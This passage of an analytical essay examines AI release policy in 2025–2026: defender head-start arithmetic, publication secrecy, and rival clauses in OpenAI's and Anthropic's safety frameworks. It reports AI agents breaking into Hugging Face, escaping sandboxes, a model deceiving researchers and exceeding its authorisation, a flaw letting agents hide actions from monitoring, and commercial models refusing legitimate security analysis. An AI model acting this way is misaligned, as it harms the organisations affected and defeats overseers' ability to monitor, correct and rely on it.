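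μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Suppose μ is 4 a year, so defenders need three months on average, and λ is 2 a year, so attackers need six. The window is half a year. The two rates add up to 6 a year, so the chance that at least one side finishes within the window is 1 − e^(−3), or 95 per cent. The chance that the defenders are the first to finish is 4/6, whenever that happens. Multiplying the two gives a 63 per cent chance that the defenders finish first and within the window. The table varies each quantity in turn.

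| Deployment rate | Substitution rate | Window | Chance of a useful head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 a year | 2 a year | 6 months | 63% |
| 4 a year | 2 a year | 2 weeks | 14% |
| 4 a year | 2 a year | No public release | 67% |
| 8 a year | 2 a year | 6 months | 79% |
| 1 a year | 2 a year | 6 months | 26% |
| 4 a year | 4 a year | 6 months | 49% |

Extending the window indefinitely adds only 4 percentage points, because one side has almost always finished within six months. Doubling the defenders' speed adds 16 points. At these rates, Z.ai's two weeks would help little unless its partners could install repairs much faster.

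Like the earlier waiting-time formula, this one assumes constant rates and independent progress. But the publication of GLM-5.3's weights gave every attacker a new option on the same day, and an attacker's chance of finding a substitute probably rises over time as more developers reach the same level. The formula also treats a substitute as either adequate or useless, although GPT-5.5 may have been adequate for some attacks and not others. It describes a single deployment, whereas defenders have to repair thousands of programs at different speeds, and some repairs fail. It also leaves out the possibility that a selected partner leaks the model.

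### Why the model does not simply favour release

The same arithmetic can seem to support open release. If state hackers find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year, they would have a 63% chance of having the capability after six months without a release. Releasing the weights at once would raise that to 100%, a gain of e^(−1), or 37 percentage points. Small companies outside the access programme, if they find substitutes at a rate of 0.5 a year, would gain e^(−0.25), or 78 points, so defenders appear to gain about twice as much as attackers.

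But petty criminals, who have almost no other way to get the capability, would gain nearly 100 points. The calculation also counts only who has the capability, not how much harm or protection each group produces with it. One successful attack may do more harm than many defenders can prevent, and nobody can take back published weights. Commey therefore includes casual misuse, the value of wide access, the reach of defenders and irreversible losses in the full comparison.

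Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards was the best policy in 43.6 per cent of them, early access for defenders followed by public release in 31.3 per cent, controlled access in 18.3 per cent, and open weights with few restrictions in 6.8 per cent. These figures are not probabilities, and they change a lot with the range of assumptions. Controlled access, for example, was best in 7.7 per cent of cases with a narrow range and 32.3 per cent with a wide one. Open weights with safeguards did well partly because the safeguards can deter casual users, even though Commey assumes that skilled attackers will remove them.

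### What defenders did with the time

According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, and Anthropic was inviting about 150 more organisations to join. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks, according to Epoch AI. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model had not found entirely new kinds of flaw.

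These results show that defenders used their access, but a listed flaw can still be exploited until someone confirms it, writes a repair that works, and gets users to install it. The three flaws Anthropic described in its April announcement had already been repaired, but that is little evidence of how many of the thousands of others were. On 14 July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that collects reports of flaws found with AI and passes them to the people who can fix them. Commey notes that Gold Eagle had begun sorting reports, but that the announcement gave no figures for how quickly repairs followed or how much harm they prevented.

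The July attack on Hugging Face suggests how restrictions can slow defenders down. The company's security team tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack code. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines. The obstacle was the commercial models' safeguards, not Mythos Preview's limited release, and nobody measured how long the refusals delayed the team.

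On 6 October, almost exactly six months after the launch, Anthropic opened three levels of access to its advanced cyber capabilities, for which qualifying security teams could apply. Glasswing's members moved to one of these levels. Attackers had no open-weight model close to Mythos Preview for most of those six months, about as long as the window in the worked example. But according to Commey, nobody has measured the time from access to working protection. In the example, the chance that a repair came in time is 63 per cent if partners needed three months on average, and only 26 per cent if they needed a year.

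## What developers do when rivals have comparable systems

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and 16 days later OpenAI gave its customers a model with similar test scores. The two companies were in much the same position but made opposite choices, so anyone who argues that "others will do it anyway" is making a claim about what developers will decide as well as what they can build. The argument assumes that a developer will stop holding back once its rivals have a comparable system or are about to have one.

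Developers' decisions can test this prediction when their dates are known, but timing alone can be misleading. Before RoseTTAFold existed, DeepMind had already promised to release AlphaFold 2's code, and OpenAI released the full GPT-2 on its original schedule even though others had built larger models by then. A developer may also have several reasons for a choice and mention only the most respectable one.

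### Publishing less after ChatGPT

In February 2023, three months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told the company's researchers to hold off sharing their work outside the company. They had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. According to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World*, Dean said OpenAI had kept up with Google by reading its papers. Google would now publish research only after turning it into products.

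A company that expected its rivals to make the same discoveries anyway would have had little reason to hold back its papers. Doing so risks losing researchers, who value publication and may move to an employer that allows it. Google evidently believed that its papers saved competitors a useful amount of time.

DeepMind, by then the centre of Google's AI work, later tightened its publication rules. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) cites a Financial Times report based on interviews with seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reports that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One current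 researcher told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

Six months is a modest delay. Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic progress halves the computing needed for a given performance every 8.4 months. A rival whose methods were all six months out of date would need about 1.6 times as much computing as DeepMind for the same result. The real handicap must be smaller, since rivals also do their own research, read other people's papers and hire new staff. But even a 1.2- or 1.3-fold advantage in computing is worth having for a company that spends billions on chips.

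Some of the restrictions had little to do with slowing rivals. DeepMind also blocked papers whose comparisons with competitors made its Gemini models look bad, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

Not all of Google's leaders have blamed publication for the company's lost lead. Co-founder Sergey Brin said at Stanford University in December 2025 that Google had invested too little in the transformer after publishing it, and had been too nervous to release a chatbot that might say foolish things. If he is right, keeping the transformer secret in 2017 would have helped Google much less than building a large language model. But OpenAI did need the paper, so publication and Google's later neglect probably both contributed to the lost lead.

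OpenAI was ahead of Google but became more secretive at almost the same time. It had described GPT-3's design and main settings in detail, but when it announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it published test results and no information about the model's size, hardware, training data or training method. It gave competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more pressing reason at that point.

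The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard from Stanford and other universities, gives a rough measure of the trend by awarding developers up to 100 points for disclosing things such as training data, computing and the effects of their models. The average score rose from 37 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Part of the fall comes from changes to the index, which used new criteria and added companies in 2025. The 2024 rise came after Google and OpenAI had become more secretive about their methods, so developers can disclose more about their products overall while still withholding what competitors would most like to know.

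### Open weights after DeepSeek R1

Competition made Google and OpenAI share less of their research, but it later pushed OpenAI towards publishing weights. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Eleven days later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on Reddit that he thought the company had been on the wrong side of history over open source. He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that changing course wasn't the company's highest priority. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, two open-weight reasoning models that were its first open language models since GPT-2.

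OpenAI used its rivals' models as a baseline for judging the risk of releasing gpt-oss. Its researchers trained the larger gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The trained model was less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model, and at most slightly better at biology than existing open models. OpenAI counted these findings among its reasons for the release. It had also postponed the release in July to run more safety tests, so competition from R1 had not made it abandon caution.

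The timing is consistent with R1 having prompted the release, and Altman made his remark while answering questions about DeepSeek's success. But OpenAI also stood to gain customers who wanted to run a model on their own machines, and it gave up little by publishing something weaker than its best closed models. Because OpenAI gave away a level of capability that others had already made free, the episode is weak evidence that it would have published its strongest model in response to a rival's.

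Meta is a harder case because it changed direction twice. In July 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source", citing the risk from far more advanced AI (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). On an earnings call he denied that his thinking had "particularly changed", pointing out that Meta had never published all its models (Engadget, *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*). In April 2026 Meta released its new model, Muse Spark, as a closed service.

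Four months later, on 10 August, Meta returned to publishing model weights. It released those of another model, Muse Glimmer, and announced that a version of Muse Spark would follow within weeks, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI* (2026). Fortune (2026) identified that version as Muse Spark 1.2, the most advanced model Meta had on the market. Zuckerberg argued against restricting foreign open models and wanted American ones to become the best in the world.

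Strong Chinese open-weight models were available both when Meta closed its models and when it reopened them, so their existence can't explain both decisions. Safety doesn't explain the reopening very well either, since Meta was planning to publish a more capable model than any it had when Zuckerberg wrote his warning. A commercial explanation fits better, because Meta was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in selling closed models. A company in that position loses less by giving a model away and may gain users and political support.

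### Claude's delay in 2022

In an early attempt to hold back a whole product, Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and Anthropic released Claude the following March. In a statement of its views on AI safety, Anthropic explained that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had become smaller, a reason very close to "others have done it anyway".

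Anthropic also had a business reason for release, since it needed revenue and investment to train its next models. ChatGPT had shown that millions of people wanted a chatbot, and Anthropic could not have known the size of that market in the summer of 2022. ChatGPT therefore strengthened the commercial case for release as well as weakening the safety case for waiting.

Anthropic's restraint may still have had a larger effect than the usual argument allows. If it had released Claude in the summer of 2022, the public would have had a capable chatbot perhaps three to six months earlier. Google restricted its papers three months after ChatGPT appeared, and other companies also reacted quickly. An earlier Claude might have prompted these reactions sooner, though a small, little-known company might have attracted less attention than OpenAI did.

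### OpenAI's clause on other developers

By 2025 a developer could write its rivals' behaviour into its safety rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases the protections a model needs before release on how much the model could contribute to severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model reaches the High level if it significantly increases an existing danger, and the Critical level if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent.

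In a section on marginal risk, OpenAI considered what to do if another developer released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires, but only after it had rigorously confirmed what the other developer had done. It attached three conditions:

- OpenAI judges that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
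- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to support that claim.

The third condition limits a race to the bottom but still lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards a great deal. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival's stopped 40 per cent, OpenAI could meet the third condition by stopping 41 per cent. Any stricter limit would have to come mainly from the first condition, which depends on whether would-be attackers can use the rival's model just as easily and get as much from it. If they can, OpenAI's stricter safeguards prevent very little harm. If the rival's model is weaker or harder to get, relaxing those safeguards could add a lot of risk.

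The first condition, that relaxing safeguards adds only a small risk, is also weaker when several developers apply it separately. Suppose the careless rival has created a risk of 100 units, and each of ten other developers would add 1 unit by relaxing its safeguards. Each can reasonably call an increase of 1 per cent small. If all ten relax, the total rises to 110, and a developer reviewing its rules the following year starts from that higher baseline.

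OpenAI also considers rivals in its ordinary release decisions, where it has no duty to announce that they affected the outcome. Its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that recommends whether to release a model, has to consider the "baseline risk from other deployments". In principle, this could make OpenAI more cautious or less, because a rival's careful safeguards lower the baseline and make the risk OpenAI adds stand out more. But the marginal-risk section permits OpenAI to weaken its safeguards in response to a careless rival and doesn't require it to improve them when a rival does better.

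### Anthropic's lead condition

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to keep the risks of its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) cites a collective action problem: if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company still promised some protections regardless of what its rivals do, including safeguards against people with basic scientific training using its models to make chemical or biological weapons.

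For more advanced systems, it made the commitments below. They concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
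| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these covers a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards. This is when people most often argue that others will do it anyway, and it may well be the most likely situation. Mythos Preview had close rivals within months, including GLM-5.3, whose safeguards Anthropic's researchers found easy to bypass.

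The commitment to pause when ahead also tends to expire as rivals catch up. Anthropic says it will delay "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". Suppose it is six months ahead and regards three months as significant. If its rivals continue at their usual pace, the lead shrinks by a month for every month Anthropic waits, so the commitment lasts about three months. Anthropic gave no number for a significant lead, and it has to judge the lead without seeing its rivals' unreleased models. It acknowledged that it often wouldn't have enough information to know which situation applied. DeepMind kept Gopher secret for a year, which shows how large a mistake that can cause.

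A developer can reasonably commit to pausing only when it is ahead. If followers depend on the leader's results, a pause by the leader slows the whole field, while a company in third place that stops training mainly affects its own customers. But the argument for dropping the older commitment rested on a forecast. Anthropic feared that a careful developer would pause while careless ones moved ahead, and wrote that this situation "has not yet arisen".

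Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes a second reason, unrelated to rivals. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a danger threshold could trigger very expensive protections or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare it. Assessments may be more honest under a rule with weaker consequences.

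Critics and defenders also disagree about how much changed. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepted that people had easily got the impression that Anthropic had firmly promised to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter in the LessWrong forum's discussion of the piece quoted an earlier description of such policies, under which a developer would delay "if needed" until its protections were ready, and thought it would be odd to read that as "unless other groups are not also delaying". If Karnofsky is right, the old promise was already conditional. The new version makes the condition explicit, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has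 an appendix on competitors.

### Pausing while rivals carried on

OpenAI's conduct later that year is the best evidence that a developer can show restraint despite competition. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. By August the company also thought that Astra, its next model, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. It stopped some training in August and more in September, then scrapped a finished model.

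| OpenAI's decision | Immediate reason | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in training models for deployment, announced 18 August | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's cyber abilities | Lasted two weeks; the largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August |
| Pause in training its most capable models, September | A research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access | Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |
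| GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, September | The model exceeded its instructions in internal tests | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |

During the August pause, OpenAI had a reason to stop that did not depend on other companies. Under its own framework, it had committed to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached that level and needed stronger protection. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was also rewriting the framework at the time, so it was following a rule it could have tried to weaken.

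Other developers did not stop when OpenAI did. Meta published Muse Glimmer in August, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. OpenAI could have cited either as a reason to continue.

Before ending its September pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found unknown software flaws and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the faults it had found and cut the models off from the internet before it resumed training. The pause therefore had a specific task and a condition for ending, which may have made it easier to defend inside a company under commercial pressure.

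OpenAI gave up more when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, because it had planned to launch the model in October. The model was supposed to be much better at working without help. But during tests it didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its tasks, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, telling reporters that the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

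Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks past the planned date for an improved Astra. In the meantime, OpenAI had two other new models to offer, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, which it had released a week before the news came out. The replacement arrived days before Anthropic's stock-market debut, while OpenAI was also raising money. Competition probably helped keep the delay short, though it evidently did not prevent it.

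The training pauses also slowed progress only slightly. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so 25 days without progress would lower it by about one point, less than the 1.7 points by which GPT-5.5 Pro had beaten GPT-5.4 Pro. This rough estimate treats the two pauses as complete stops, which they were not, but leaves out the longer hold on the largest run.

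A continuing precaution may have delayed OpenAI as much as both pauses together. Constantin estimated the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent of computing. If it applied to all training, OpenAI would need 1.2 times as much computing for the same result. Ho and colleagues' trends imply that effective computing doubles every three and a half months, so OpenAI would lag by about four weeks. Unlike a pause, the overhead lasts as long as OpenAI keeps the monitoring.

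OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop. A model that breaks into another company's systems exposes its developer to lawsuits and regulation, and customers don't want an agent that exceeds its authority. OpenAI would face these problems whether or not its rivals behaved better. The pauses are therefore good evidence that a leading developer will stop alone to fix dangers that could quickly harm it, but much weaker evidence that it would stop to reduce a risk spread across the whole world, such as an attacker using its model when a rival's would work as well.

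Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is a better test of that kind of restraint. Anthropic kept access restricted for almost six months and did not open the model to everyone in response to a rival's release of GPT-5.5. A shortage of computing power may have contributed to that decision.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, presented the company's pauses and the withheld model as part of pacing its development. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had said pacing would make sense. Neither had paused for long by then, and a long pause would depend much more than a short one on what the other company did.

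### Two companies, each waiting for the other

The choice Anthropic and OpenAI faced in April 2026 shows how two developers can correctly believe that neither has influence alone, yet underestimate what they could achieve together. The table shows the time from Anthropic's announcement until the public could use a model at the level both companies had reached. It assumes that either company could have released its model when it was ready, that nobody else would have released a comparable model before GLM-5.3, and that GLM-5.3 was equal to theirs.

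| | OpenAI releases | OpenAI withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases | 0 days | 0 days |
| Anthropic withholds | 16 days | About 5 months |

If Anthropic expects OpenAI to release, it can truthfully say that withholding its own system would delay public access by only 16 days. OpenAI can truthfully say that withholding would cause no delay if it expects Anthropic to release. Yet if both withhold, the public waits about five months. The reasoning is circular because each company's claim is true only if the other releases, and the other may release because it also believes that "others will do it anyway."

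OpenAI was not in that position when it released GPT-5.5, because Anthropic had withheld its model. On these assumptions, OpenAI's decision made a difference of about four and a half months. OpenAI could reply that Anthropic might have ended its restriction at any time. A delay would not clearly have been beneficial either, because defenders outside Project Glasswing could also use GPT-5.5.

An agreement to withhold a system is easier to keep when each company places a high value on the delay. Suppose that each company gains 3 if both release, 5 if it releases alone, and nothing if only its rival releases. If both withhold, each gains whatever it thinks the delay is worth. If that is 6, neither gains by breaking the agreement, because releasing alone brings only 5, so each company just has to trust that the other will wait. If it is 4, both still prefer joint restraint to joint release, but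 each would gain more by releasing alone. Trust is then not enough, and somebody has to enforce the agreement or change the rewards.

Anthropic's second commitment, to delay until it matches competitors that have strong protections, is an attempt to build the necessary trust. If every leading developer adopted it, they could all stay careful. But the commitment applies only once there is strong evidence that all competitors can make the safety case, so each company could wait for the others to provide that evidence, and all of them could remain careless in the meantime.

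Outside inspection could supply some of that evidence. In October 2026 two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported on a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They had found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told them it had repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs. A rival would want that verification before relying on OpenAI's protections.

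### Developers outside the agreement

The main reply to the circularity argument is that an agreement between two companies, or even among all the American ones, would leave others free to continue. If those outsiders would soon release the same capability, joint restraint achieves little more than restraint by one company. With three outsiders, each working at the rate used in the earlier waiting-time table, the expected wait until one succeeds is only 8 months.

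The reply's reasoning is sound, but people who make it usually estimate the outsiders' speed from a period when the leaders were publishing results and selling access to their models. If losing that help halved each outsider's rate, the expected wait would be 16 months instead of 8. Z.ai made progress on exploits without access to Mythos Preview, which is a reason not to assume too large a slowdown, though Z.ai could still use GPT-5.5.

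Whether careless developers would set the pace, as Anthropic fears, also depends on how long the leaders pause. If the best outsiders are six months behind, a three-month joint pause would leave the leaders still ahead and with better protections. A year-long pause would let the outsiders overtake them, unless the outsiders joined the agreement or progressed more slowly without the leaders' help.
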